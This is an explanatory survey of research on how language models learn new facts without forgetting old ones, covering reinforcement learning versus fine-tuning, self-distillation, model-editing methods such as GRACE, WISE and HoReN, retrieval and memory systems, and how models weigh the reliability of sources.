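"RL's Razor: Why Online Reinforcement Learning Forgets Less" compares two kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of fixed example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward marks each one as right or wrong, and training shifts probability towards the right ones. The researchers trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then measured each version on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning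 forgot much less. Their scores on the six benchmarks hardly changed, while the models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost old skills as they gained the new one. A model that controls a robot arm showed the same pattern.

The explanation uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

KL divergence = sum over all answers of new probability × ln(new probability / old probability)

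Suppose a question has two right answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. One new model stops giving C and becomes proportionally more likely to give A and B, a result reinforcement learning tends to produce. Another model was trained on an answer key that lists only B.

| Model | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | KL divergence from old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 |
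| Drops the wrong answer | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Trained on the answer key | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

Both new models are always right, but the second has moved much further from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards and under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning reaches the fully correct solution closest to the starting model.

They tested the idea on a small network that had learned to recognise clothes and digits. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any even digit as a correct answer for an even image. The next table shows how well different measurements explained the amount the network forgot about clothes. An R² of 1 means the measurement accounts for all the variation in forgetting.

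| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, with old and new models swapped in the formula | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, as in the formula above | 0.93 |
| Change in weights, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Change in the network's internal signals | 0.52–0.55 |
| Total change in weights | 0.34 |

In the language models, the best measurement had an R² of 0.71. Fisher information, which EWC relies on, did only moderately well in the small network, even though the researchers computed it from the old task's data. KL divergence needs only the new task's data, so a developer could measure it during an update and stop before the model changes too much.

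Reinforcement learning protects old skills only by keeping the model close to its original behavior. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on correct labels chosen for the lowest possible KL divergence from the original model, the model forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. To test whether learning from wrong answers mattered, they trained a model only on its own correct answers, which protected old skills about as well as full reinforcement learning. Adding wrong answers to training on fixed examples did not help. They don't yet know why a large KL divergence on one task damages performance on others, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

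The finding is hard to apply to new facts. A model that has never seen an office's new address will almost never produce it by chance, so there is no correct answer for the reward to strengthen.

### Self-distillation

A model can immediately use a new fact placed in its context, and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) relies on this ability to train the weights. The method runs two copies of the same model.

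1. The teacher copy receives a question together with an expert's answer or the relevant text.
2. The student copy receives only the question and writes its own answer.
3. At every token of the student's answer, the program compares the probabilities that the two copies assign to the possible next tokens.
4. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher then slowly follows, because its weights are a running average of the student's.

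The student can learn an address that it did not produce because step 3 compares whole lists of probabilities. When the student's answer reaches the point where the address belongs, the teacher gives the correct address a high probability.

The teacher has to be accurate and close to the original model. On the tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems on its own and all of them as the teacher, when it was given worked answers. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after supervised fine-tuning.

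The researchers tested new knowledge using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Some questions were directly about the articles. Others required facts from the articles to answer but didn't mention them, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
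|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0 |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Original model, with the right article in its context | 91 | 100 |

The second row is relevant to the earlier sections because many test-time methods also learn by next-token training. After this training, the model could not answer most questions about what it had read. With self-distillation, it did almost as well as a model that had the article available.

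In another test, one model learned chemistry, tool use and medical questions in turn. With self-distillation, its earlier skills declined only slightly as it learned new ones, while with supervised fine-tuning it quickly lost them. Shenfeld and colleagues say that reducing the decline further will require other techniques. Training the student on answers the teacher had written worked better than ordinary fine-tuning but worse than training it on its own answers, so both parts of the method mattered.

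The method depends on how well the model uses its context. On the chemistry questions, a model with 3 billion parameters did worse than with supervised fine-tuning, while models with 7 billion and 14 billion did better by 4 and 7 points. Training took about four times as long as supervised fine-tuning. Some students also learned to use phrases such as "Based on the text" when they had been given no text, which the researchers largely prevented by ignoring the first few tokens during training. The method also depends on the quality of the examples. The experiments used expert ones, and the paper leaves noisy examples and user conversations to future work. A teacher that reads a false document would presumably pass on its errors as efficiently as it passes on facts from a true one.

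### Parts that update at different speeds

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), by a group that includes all three developers of Titans, divides a model into parts that update at different speeds. In a standard transformer, attention responds to every token but stores nothing permanently, while the MLPs stay fixed during use. Nested Learning adds parts that update at a range of speeds between these extremes.

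One design replaces an MLP with a chain of MLP blocks. Each block adds up its gradient steps over its own fixed interval and applies the total at the end. If the intervals are 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, the first block changes 100 times over 10,000 tokens, the second 10 times and the third once. Blocks that update often adapt and forget quickly, while slower blocks hold more lasting knowledge. If new text overwrites something in a fast block, a slower one may still contain it. In some versions, training also links the blocks' starting weights, so a slower block can help restore what a faster one lost.

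Hope, the full model, combines this chain with a new form of the Titans memory. Small networks now produce the keys and values in place of fixed grids, and they keep learning as the model reads. Similar networks set the memory's learning rate and rate of forgetting. Developers can start the chain from the MLPs of an existing model. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on continual learning, absorbing new knowledge and processing long texts.

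Updating a block less often does not by itself select what the block learns. Under the update rule, a slow block eventually applies the contributions of every token in the interval between its updates, so with equal learning rates it could move about as far as a fast block. Lasting protection of existing knowledge would have to come from lower learning rates in the slow blocks, or from the effects of passing details canceling out over a long interval. The effects of a falsehood repeated throughout the interval would not cancel out.

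### New facts and contradictory facts

The disaster articles added to the model's knowledge without reversing any of it. In *In Praise of Stubbornness*, Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025) found that this distinction matters a great deal. They sorted facts into three classes: familiar facts the model already knows, novel facts about things it has never encountered, and facts that contradict what it knows.

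Their first experiment tested whether a program could tell these apart before the model learned anything. For each fact, they ran a forward and backward pass through GPT-2 without changing its weights, and recorded simple statistics of the signals and gradients in every layer, such as the mean, spread and extremes. They then trained a standard classifier on these statistics. The classifier was right 94.7% of the time with a pretrained GPT-2 and 99.5% with a copy fine-tuned on the familiar facts.

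An update gate could use such a classifier to skip familiar facts, learn novel ones and hold contradictory ones for checking. But the high accuracy may partly reflect how the researchers made the facts. They took the contradictions from a standard dataset of false statements and had a language model invent the novel facts. For example, it changed "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French" to "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan". Such odd names may be much easier to recognise than real news.

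In the second experiment, Clemente and colleagues taught GPT-2 small 2,000 facts and then 1,000 new ones. After ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts, the model still answered about 93% of the original 2,000 correctly. The researchers then restricted the updates to certain neurons, chosen by how large their gradients had been in earlier training. Updating only little-used neurons, those with small earlier gradients, kept accuracy on the old facts above 98%, but the model needed more of these neurons to learn the new facts. Updating heavily used neurons required fewer changes but caused slightly more forgetting. The best balance came from updating the neurons with the largest gradients for the new facts, excluding heavily used ones. Updating random neurons preserved old facts about as well as updating little-used ones, so most of the protection may have come from changing fewer neurons.

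In the third experiment, the model learned 1,000 facts that contradicted the 1,000 it had just learned. Whichever neurons the researchers updated, the model lost many of its original 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to either set. As few as 10 to 100 contradictions reduced accuracy on unrelated facts to below 60%. Full fine-tuning also needed twice as many passes to learn contradictory facts as novel ones. ROME and MEMIT, two methods designed to edit individual facts, had similar trouble when making many edits.

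The researchers do not establish why this happens. The model may have to change much more to reverse a confident answer than to supply a missing one, which would fit the finding about KL divergence. The training may also have made the problem worse than it would be in practice, because the model had just been drilled on the facts it then had to reverse.

GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-J-6B, with about 6 billion, showed the same damage from contradictions. Both models are small and old by current standards, and all the facts were short, simple statements. Clemente and colleagues note that larger models are hard to test because researchers can track only a small part of what they know. The experiments with sparse memory and self-distillation were not designed to reverse facts that the model already held, so they do not settle whether the finding holds more widely. If contradictions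 do similar damage in larger models, corrections will be the riskiest updates, although they are among the most useful.

Clemente and colleagues suggest keeping the old fact and adding its context instead of overwriting it. People who learned that Pluto was no longer a planet still remember that it used to count as one. A model could similarly learn that "the office was in Leeds until May and is now in York", which is closer to a novel fact than to a contradiction. The researchers have not tested this, and it would not help a model decide whether the new claim is true, a problem discussed in a later section.

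### When a new fact spills into other answers

A model can also keep its old facts but apply a new one where it does not belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion. A model then described polluted water as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion", and used the same word for sand and human skin.

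The Google DeepMind team wrote 1,320 such texts with the help of another language model, built around 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs and foods. They trained on each text in a separate experiment, mixing it into ordinary training for 20 to 40 batches. They then measured

spillover = average of (keyword's probability after training / its probability before)

over unrelated prompts on the same theme, such as "The color of sand typically is". A ratio can be large even when the word remains unlikely, but the researchers confirmed that the models did write the keywords more often. Prompts on other themes showed much less spillover.

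The best predictor of whether a keyword would spill into other answers was how surprising it was in its text before training. If the model gave the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000, it usually spilled over. There was little spillover above that level. This pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce it. A gate that selects surprising inputs would therefore tend to select the facts that spread most. Putting the same text in the context instead of training on it caused much less spillover.

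Sun and colleagues tested two remedies:

- **Stepping stones.** They rewrote the text so that other words led up to the surprising one. A sentence about joy might first mention a vivid red pigment and only then call it vermilion. This reduced spillover by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the text. It also supports the idea that surprise causes spillover, because the rewriting lowered the surprise and preserved the meaning.
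- **Ignoring the largest changes.** They discarded the 8% of weight changes that were largest and kept the rest. In PaLM 2, spillover fell by a median of 96%, with little effect on how well the model remembered the text or predicted Wikipedia articles. Gemma and Llama gave similar results.

They found the second remedy by accident and can't fully explain it. Keeping only the largest 15% of changes preserved both the memory and the spillover, so the largest changes seem sufficient but not necessary for learning the text. Like the clipping that worked well for image classifiers, the remedy limits the strongest effects of a single input.

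These tests measured how well a model had learned a text by the probability it assigned to the text's keyword in the original wording. They do not show whether the remedies preserve a fact's useful consequences, such as a new answer about the nearest station after an office moves.

### When a network stops learning

Protecting old knowledge is of limited use if the network gradually loses its ability to learn, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) demonstrated the problem on a sequence of thousands of image-classification tasks and found that the loss could be severe. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) cites several other studies of it, including work by Dohare and colleagues from 2021 and 2024.

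A network can lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, through a common type of unit that outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If training pushes that total below zero for every example, the unit's slope is also zero, so gradient steps no longer change its weights. As these units accumulate, the network has fewer left to learn with. Units without this cut-off don't have the problem, and *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* reports that networks made entirely of linear layers do not lose plasticity. But those networks can represent only simple relationships, so the paper's method aims to balance linear and nonlinear units.

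*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* proposes continual backpropagation, which takes ordinary gradient steps but also regularly resets a small number of little-used units to random starting values. In the paper's experiments, this kept the network able to learn throughout a long sequence of image tasks. A preliminary test with reinforcement learning also gave good results.

These demonstrations do not establish that large language models lose plasticity in the same way. The language-model experiments in this section, one with three skills and another with 1,000 facts, were also too short to show whether they do. An assistant that learned every day for years would go through a much longer sequence.

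EWC can reduce plasticity for a different reason, because each task adds its own penalty. Suppose a weight's best value is 0 for every old task, and each of those tasks adds 1 to λF. A new task for which the best value is 1 can move the weight to 0.5 after one old task, but only to 0.1 after nine. Resets avoid this stiffness but could cause forgetting. Clemente and colleagues stored new facts in little-used neurons to protect old ones, and a method that keeps resetting such neurons could erase a fact the model rarely uses.

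## Can new information be stored outside the original weights?

Penalties and sparse updates limit the damage from changing a model's weights. A developer can avoid that damage altogether by freezing the weights and storing new information elsewhere. The system must then check, for each question, whether any of the stored information applies.

### Context, retrieval and memory files

The simplest place to put new information is the context. The model can use it immediately, without training, but has to process the text again in every conversation. A 20,000-token handbook pasted into 1,000 conversations adds 20 million tokens to process, unless the provider can reuse some of the computation. The context also has a maximum length.

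Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) keeps documents in a searchable collection and copies only the ones that match a question into the context. It depends on the search finding the right document and on the model using it properly. Models often use plain facts well, as in the earlier test with disaster articles, but applying rules is harder. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an agent, a model that can use tools, serves a bank's customers and has to find the relevant rules among about 700 documents. Leading models had a published success rate of about 25%. Putting the necessary documents directly into their instructions raised the best results only to about 40%, so better search alone would leave most of these tasks unsolved.

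Memory files hold notes that a model or another program writes for later use. They can record lessons that no existing document contains, but somebody or something has to choose what to write and keep the file short. In work by Zahn and Chana, cited by Tablan and colleagues, condensing a memory lost 60% of its facts and silently dropped some rules about how the model should behave.

### SERAC: a classifier that judges scope

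Model editing methods are meant to change a model's answers to particular questions without retraining it. The three standard measures are reliability, the share of edited questions that get the new answer; generalisation, the same share for paraphrases of those questions; and locality, the share of unrelated questions whose answers stay the same.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, proposed a system called SERAC that never touches the original model:

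1. It stores each edit as text, such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson".
2. When a question arrives, a small scope classifier estimates the probability that each stored edit applies to it.
3. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small model answers, using the question and that edit.
4. Otherwise the original model answers.

For some questions, it is hard to judge whether they fall within an edit's scope. The edit about Boris Johnson should also change the answer to "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", while a correction about the submarine class of the USS *Lawrence* should not affect a question about the USS *Sumner*. The table shows how often the classifier judged scope correctly on question answering and fact-checking. The fact-checking data did not separate easy from hard questions within scope.

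| Type of input | Question answering | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | 98.5% | 90.9% (easy and hard together) |
| In scope, hard | 85.5% | – |
| Out of scope, easy | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Out of scope, hard | 96.7% | 70.6% |

Most of SERAC's errors came from the classifier. The second model answered 98.7% of the hard in-scope questions correctly when given the right edit, but only 4.2% of the hard out-of-scope ones, so a question sent to it by mistake almost always gets a wrong answer. The fact-checking inputs were difficult partly because many differed only in a number, such as 105,000 or 111,000 coronavirus deaths.

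Mitchell and colleagues also tried a version without the second model, in which the original model read the retrieved edit. This version had a success rate of 48.7% on ordinary questions, against 98.6% for SERAC. The original model was T5-large, an older system with 770 million parameters. The disaster-article result suggests that newer models follow retrieved text much better.

SERAC handled 75 edits with almost no loss of accuracy. Each edit took about 3 kilobytes, but the memory grows without limit. The classifier and second model must also be trained on example edits, and they can slow the system down. On fact-checking, where the classifier compared each edit and input in full, the time per input rose from 7 to 19 milliseconds.

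### GRACE: a radius around each edit

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, moved the decision inside the network and replaced the trained classifier with a distance. Their method, GRACE, attaches a list of edits to one layer. To make an edit, it saves the signals entering that layer as a key. It then trains a value, a replacement for the layer's output that leads the rest of the network to the right answer. Each key also has a radius. For every later input,

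layer output = the nearest key's value, if its distance is less than its radius; otherwise the frozen layer's usual output

Suppose a company has stored its York office's new address under the question "Where is the York office?", with a radius of 1. The table uses invented distances of 0.4 and 1.7 for four other questions.

| Question | Distance | Should the edit apply? | Does it apply? | Answer |
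|---|---|---|---|---|
| What's the York office's address? | 0.4 | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Where is the Leeds office? | 0.4 | No | Yes | York's address, which is wrong |
| How do I get to your branch in York? | 1.7 | Yes | No | Old address, which is wrong |
| Who wrote *Emma*? | 1.7 | No | No | Unchanged |

A radius of 2 would fix the branch question but make the one about *Emma* return an address. A radius of 0.3 would fix the Leeds question but miss the paraphrase in the first row. No radius works for all four, because the distance between signals only roughly reflects meaning.

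GRACE adjusts its radii as edits arrive. Suppose a second correction is 1.7 away from the first key, and new keys also start with a radius of 1. The two regions would overlap, since 1.7 is less than 1 + 1. If both corrections have the same answer, GRACE enlarges the first radius to 2 instead of adding a key. If the answers differ, it adds a key and sets both radii to 0.85, half the distance between the two keys.

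In the original experiments, GRACE made 1,000 corrections to a question-answering model with 60 million parameters. The model then scored 0.96 out of 1 on the corrected questions and 0.69 on its old test, down from 0.72 before editing. Fine-tuning the model instead gave scores of 0.82 and 0.56. GRACE needed only 137 keys because many corrections shared one. When Hartvigsen and colleagues used GRACE to correct 1,392 sentences in biographies, it needed 1,341 keys because almost every sentence was different. In a longer test, searching about 4,500 keys made a model 1.32 times slower.

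GRACE also leaves related answers out of date. If an edit changes the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, its answer about the second-to-last pandemic stays the same.

### WISE: a second copy of one layer

In 2024, researchers tested GRACE on larger language models and found that it rarely recognised a paraphrase. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, suggest that the signals for a single token are a poor guide to whether two questions mean the same thing. Their alternative copies one grid of weights from an MLP and trains only the copy, called the side memory. A router compares the two grids for each question:

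score = size of the difference between the side memory's output and the original grid's output

Training pushes this score up for edited questions and down for unrelated ones. WISE saves the lowest score among its edits as a threshold and uses the side memory for any question that scores higher. If three edits score 22, 14 and 9, the threshold is 9. One low-scoring edit therefore makes the router more likely to use the side memory for any question.

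WISE trains groups of edits on different random subsets of the copied weights, then merges the results, to keep the edits from overwriting one another. The next table gives scores for LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Both methods left all the unrelated answers unchanged.

| Number of edits | GRACE: edited questions | GRACE: paraphrases | WISE: edited questions | WISE: paraphrases |
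|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| 10 | 96% | 16% | 94% | 88% |
| 100 | 96% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| 1,000 | 93% | 8% | 77% | 72% |

GRACE has perfect locality but generalises poorly, both because few questions other than the edited ones fall within an edit's radius. WISE recognises paraphrases but gradually loses edits, because the edits share a limited number of weights. Removing the router's training objective raised WISE's scores after 1,000 edits to 84% on edited questions and 79% on paraphrases, but reduced locality from 100% to 72%.

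Routing errors also lowered the scores of a version of WISE with several side memories. After 3,000 edits, it averaged 73% over the three measures. It would have averaged 82% if the router had always chosen the right memory.

### Successors and longer sequences of edits

Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, kept GRACE's separate entries and changed how it compares them. HoReN ignores the strength of the signals and compares only their direction, using cosine similarity. It also moves each question's signals slightly towards the stored keys before deciding whether one matches:

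new direction = 0.9 × question + 0.1 × blend of keys, rescaled to length 1

The blend gives much more weight to similar keys. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and a paraphrase has a similarity of 0.78 to the right key. If that key dominates the blend, the step raises the similarity to 0.82 and the edit applies. An unrelated question with a similarity of 0.30 would reach at most about 0.40. Repeating the step many times would move even unrelated questions close to a stored key, so HoReN takes it only once.

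With 1,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1, comparing directions raised success on paraphrases from 7% to 33%, and the extra step raised it to 93%. But when one key dominates, the step has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 0.80 to about 0.76. The comparison kept the threshold fixed, so it doesn't show how much a lower threshold alone would have helped.

The table compares four methods after 1,000 edits to the same model. AlphaEdit changes the model's own weights, but only in directions that should not disturb a sample of its existing knowledge.

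| Method | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 99% | 5% | 100% |
| WISE | 62% | 59% | 99% |
| AlphaEdit | 97% | 92% | 74% |
| HoReN | 99% | 93% | 99% |

After 5,000 edits, AlphaEdit left only 3% of unrelated answers unchanged. HoReN stayed above 89% on all three measures after 50,000.

These tests make locality look easier than it is, because the unrelated questions have little in common with the edits. On WikiBigEdit, a benchmark whose unrelated questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts, HoReN preserved only 63% to 68% of the answers, compared with 17% to 27% for AlphaEdit. At HoReN's rate, about a third of the questions about other offices in the office example might get a different answer.

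Other recent methods also address the boundary between relevant and irrelevant questions. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) treats a question as irrelevant if its similarity is below 0.9, and reports stable results through 1,000 edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) updates the memory entries for several wordings of a fact together, so that paraphrases retrieve it, and reports high success through 5,000 edits. *When to Write and When to Suppress* (2026) found that different benchmarks reward different boundaries, which suggests that a threshold tuned on one set of questions may not suit another.

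*LadderEdit* (2026) points out that edits compete for space in a memory of fixed size. Storing them as separate entries takes more space with each edit. HoReN adds about 4 million numbers per 1,000 edits and becomes larger than WISE after about 14,000 or 15,000 edits. LadderEdit compresses individual edits to save space.

### When a closed gate guarantees no change

GRACE leaves an answer unchanged if the question falls outside every radius. In *Modality-Gated Deep Adapters*, Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues (2026) prove a similar guarantee for a whole network, with no uncertainty about which inputs it covers. They worked with an embedding model, which converts text, images and video into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare. A company may have stored these lists for millions of documents, and even a small change to the model would make new lists inconsistent with the old ones.

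They wanted to add audio without changing anything else. After each of the model's 28 layers, they attached a small adapter, A, with a gate:

- If the input contains audio, the layer's output h becomes h + A(h).
- If it doesn't, the program returns h before it runs any part of the adapter.

The proof goes layer by layer. When the gate is closed, the first layer receives the same input as in the original model and performs the same operations with the same frozen weights. The attached code returns that layer's output unchanged, so the second layer also receives the same input, and so on to the last. The final output must therefore be identical to the original model's, however long the adapters have trained. An ordinary LoRA adapter doesn't guarantee this because it runs on every input.

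Returning early is safer than multiplying the adapter's output by zero. A faulty adapter could output infinity, and in computer arithmetic zero times infinity is an error value, which would corrupt the result. Tonmoy and colleagues checked text, image and video outputs with the gates closed and found a maximum difference of exactly zero. The guarantee holds only for the same hardware and settings, and it doesn't cover text that accompanies audio, because an open gate affects the whole input.

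This works because the gate depends on the input's type. A program can detect audio without interpreting the recording. Thermal images are harder to detect because the model receives them in the same format as ordinary photographs, so the researchers made the calling program declare when an image is thermal. A company could use the same approach to switch on an adapter for one department's requests. That would determine who gets the new information but not which of their questions require it.

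The questions about the York and Leeds offices are both short texts from the same kind of user. They differ only in meaning, so the gate can misclassify them. The proof would still hold whenever the gate closed, but it could not guarantee that the gate would close for the Leeds question.

### Learning on the Job

An outside memory can also hold lessons from experience. Tablan and colleagues tested this on the banking benchmark described above, using a memory system called Spark and agents with frozen weights. The researchers all work for The Memory Company, which makes Spark.

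The benchmark has 97 tasks. In each, the agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database, and it succeeds if the final records are correct. Every agent attempted each task four times and could search the bank's documents. The researchers compared three conditions:

- **No memory.** The agent kept nothing between attempts.
- **Experience.** After each attempt, the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. It then wrote a lesson for later use. After a failure, it could record what to avoid but could not claim to know the right action.
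- **Instruction.** After a failure, the agent also received the correct sequence of actions and wrote a rule based on it.

Each rule had the form "when this happens, do that". The agent had to search the memory itself during later conversations. It could save lessons only after a conversation ended, which kept out of the memory any mistakes the agent had made confidently along the way.

Mistral Large, an open model, ran under all three conditions. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger commercial model, ran without memory and with instruction. In a second experiment, each model used the memory the other had built from corrections, without adding to it.

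| Model and condition | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no memory | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral, experience | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral, instruction | 17.0% | 32 |
| Mistral, using Sonnet's memory | 28.9% | 51 |
| Sonnet, no memory | 24.8% | 40 |
| Sonnet, instruction | 39.7% | 62 |
| Sonnet, using Mistral's memory | 31.4% | 46 |

The improvement came between attempts, as we would expect if the memory was responsible. With instruction, Mistral solved 9 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth, while Sonnet went from 26 to 48. Mistral did better with Sonnet's memory (28.9%) than with its own, but the average for its own memory includes a first attempt when that memory was empty or only partly filled. Its fourth attempt, at 24%, is a fairer comparison.

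New rules did not seem to disrupt much of what Mistral could already do. Of the 13 tasks it could solve without memory, it solved 11 with experience and 10 with instruction, and losses this small could be due to chance. But it did not apply its lessons consistently. After a success, it succeeded again on the next attempt 88% of the time with experience and 65% of the time with instruction.

The experiment's main limit is that the agents repeated the same tasks. Customers' wording varied, so an agent still had to recognise the situation, and the results with borrowed memories suggest that the rules can help models other than the one that wrote them. But the agents tried every task once before repeating any, so by the later tasks the memory already held lessons from most of the earlier ones. Even so, success on first attempts was about the same as without memory. Tablan and colleagues think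 this is because each task depends on its own rule. The agents improved at situations they had met before, but showed no sign of a more general skill in banking.

Even with the written lessons, the agents often failed familiar tasks. By the fourth attempt, they had received the correct actions after every earlier failure, but Mistral still failed about three-quarters of the tasks and Sonnet about half. The feedback was always accurate, unlike most feedback from real customers. Each condition ran only once, and the study did not include a model that learned from the same corrections by changing its weights.

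### Weights or outside storage?

Storing new information outside the weights usually makes it available faster. SERAC adds an edit by saving a line of text. GRACE needs 100 gradient steps to train a value but took about half as long per edit as fine-tuning in one test. Changing the main weights also requires a new round of evaluation and safety checks, as Tablan and colleagues note. But outside storage makes answering slower, because each question requires a search, extra text in the context, or both. Knowledge in the weights adds no time to an answer, so the weights are a better place for information that most questions need.

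An answer is easier to trace to its source when new information is stored as separate entries. A retrieval system can show which document it used, and a developer can inspect GRACE's list to see which key an answer came from. A gradient step leaves no record of where a fact came from.

Separate entries are also easier to delete. Removing a GRACE key restores the frozen model's behaviour for the questions that key covered. A developer who has fine-tuned a model on 1,000 facts in sequence and wants to remove the tenth can restore the parameters saved just before that fact was added, but this also removes the 990 that followed. Entries stored outside the weights are harder to delete once they are combined. WISE merges groups of edits into one grid, and Spark can write new rules that summarise several old ones. Such a rule could keep a customer's information after someone deletes the original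 note. Deleting entries also can't remove anything the frozen model learned in its original training.

The best argument for storing new information in the weights is that this may teach skills more deeply than text can, although the evidence is mixed. Plain facts don't seem to need to be in the weights if retrieval works, since self-distillation came close to having the right article in the context but did not beat it. The banking results suggest that a written rule is less effective when a task takes many steps. Text can't teach some abilities at all, such as the embedding model's ability to interpret thermal images. The model ranked the right description among its top ten for 22% of these images without the thermal adapters and about 78% with them.

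Those adapters are trained weights added beside the original ones. A developer can therefore train a new skill without changing the frozen model, as long as there is a reliable way to decide when to use it. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) applies this idea to facts. It stores edits in LoRA adapters and chooses among them by meaning, which again raises the problem of scope, or deciding which inputs an edit should affect.

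Mitchell and colleagues suggest, but did not test, storing edits first in a memory outside the model and later in the weights of a copy. Developers would periodically train the copy to reproduce the whole system's answers, then empty the memory. This would keep the memory small, but training the copy would carry the usual risk of forgetting, and developers could no longer individually delete edits that had been trained into it.

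None of these arrangements protects against false information. If someone changes the company's website to show the wrong address for the York office, the search will find that page whenever a customer asks, and a model that follows its documents closely will repeat the error. A later correction may not replace it. When a new edit contradicts a stored one, HoReN keeps both and uses the one whose key is closer to the question, regardless of which is newer or better supported. Spark filters malicious entries and ranks memories partly by estimated trust, but the banking experiment used only accurate feedback, so it did not test these defences.

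## How can a model tell which claims to believe?

To avoid learning or repeating false claims, a system must estimate how likely each claim is to be true. By Bayes' rule, that estimate depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand and how reliable its source is. In this section, a model "believes" a claim if it gives the claim as its answer.

### Bayes' rule for a claim

Suppose a source asserts a claim with probability 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false. The prior is the claim's probability before the source asserts it. Afterwards,

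probability = (0.95 × prior) / (0.95 × prior + 0.05 × (1 − prior))

The source's report raises the probability of a claim from 0.5 to 0.95, but if the prior is 0.01, the probability rises only to 0.16, so the claim is still probably false. The arithmetic is easier with odds. A prior of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, and the report multiplies them by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19, which gives 19 to 99.

| Prior | Evidence | Probability afterwards |
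|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | One source | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | One source | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | Two independent sources | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | One source and a copy of it | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | A source that asserts true and false claims equally often | 0.5 |

The probability a language model assigns to a claim's words is an unreliable prior for whether the claim is true. It measures how likely the text is, so it is high for a popular myth and low for a true statement in unusual wording.

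A model may give a claim a low prior probability because it has no evidence favoring any of many possibilities, or because it has evidence for a different one. Suppose an office could be at any of 1,000 addresses, all equally likely. A source gives the right address 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other 999 at random. Any address it gives had a prior probability of only 0.001 but is now 95% likely to be right, because a mistaken source would rarely have picked that one. The low prior is no reason for doubt here, but it should make the model suspicious if it comes from good evidence for a different address.

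The source's two probabilities are harder to find because estimating them requires a record of its past claims, checked against the truth. Fact-checkers keep such records for some news outlets, but nobody has one for a customer who opens a chat window for the first time. Even a good record can mislead, since a source may be honest about everything except the claim it profits from.

### Sources named in the prompt

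Researchers have tested whether models take a source's reliability into account when the prompt names the source. These tests don't change the models' weights, so they measure how models judge a claim but not what they would learn from training on it.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models, Gemma and Qwen, four-option questions along with another predictor's choice. Only the predictor's stated accuracy varied. At 25% accuracy, the predictor is no better than a random guess, so its choice should have no effect. At 0%, its choice must be wrong, so the models should move away from it. Both models moved towards the predictor's choice in both cases.

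Models differ in how much a source's stated reliability affects them. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) measured how often models followed a source's wrong answer. Gemma did so in 1.3% of cases when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable and in 58.6% when it described the source as 90% reliable. Claude's rate rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. GPT-5.4's rate changed little, and Qwen3-32B followed sources with low and high stated reliability about equally often.

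Most real sources don't come with a reliability percentage. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek et al., 2026) tested 13 models on questions with numerical answers. After each model answered, the researchers told it that a real news outlet had given a different figure, usually a wrong one, and asked again. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change in a model's answer had a correlation of only 0.03 with outside experts' ratings of the outlet's reliability and 0.07 with the outlet's popularity.

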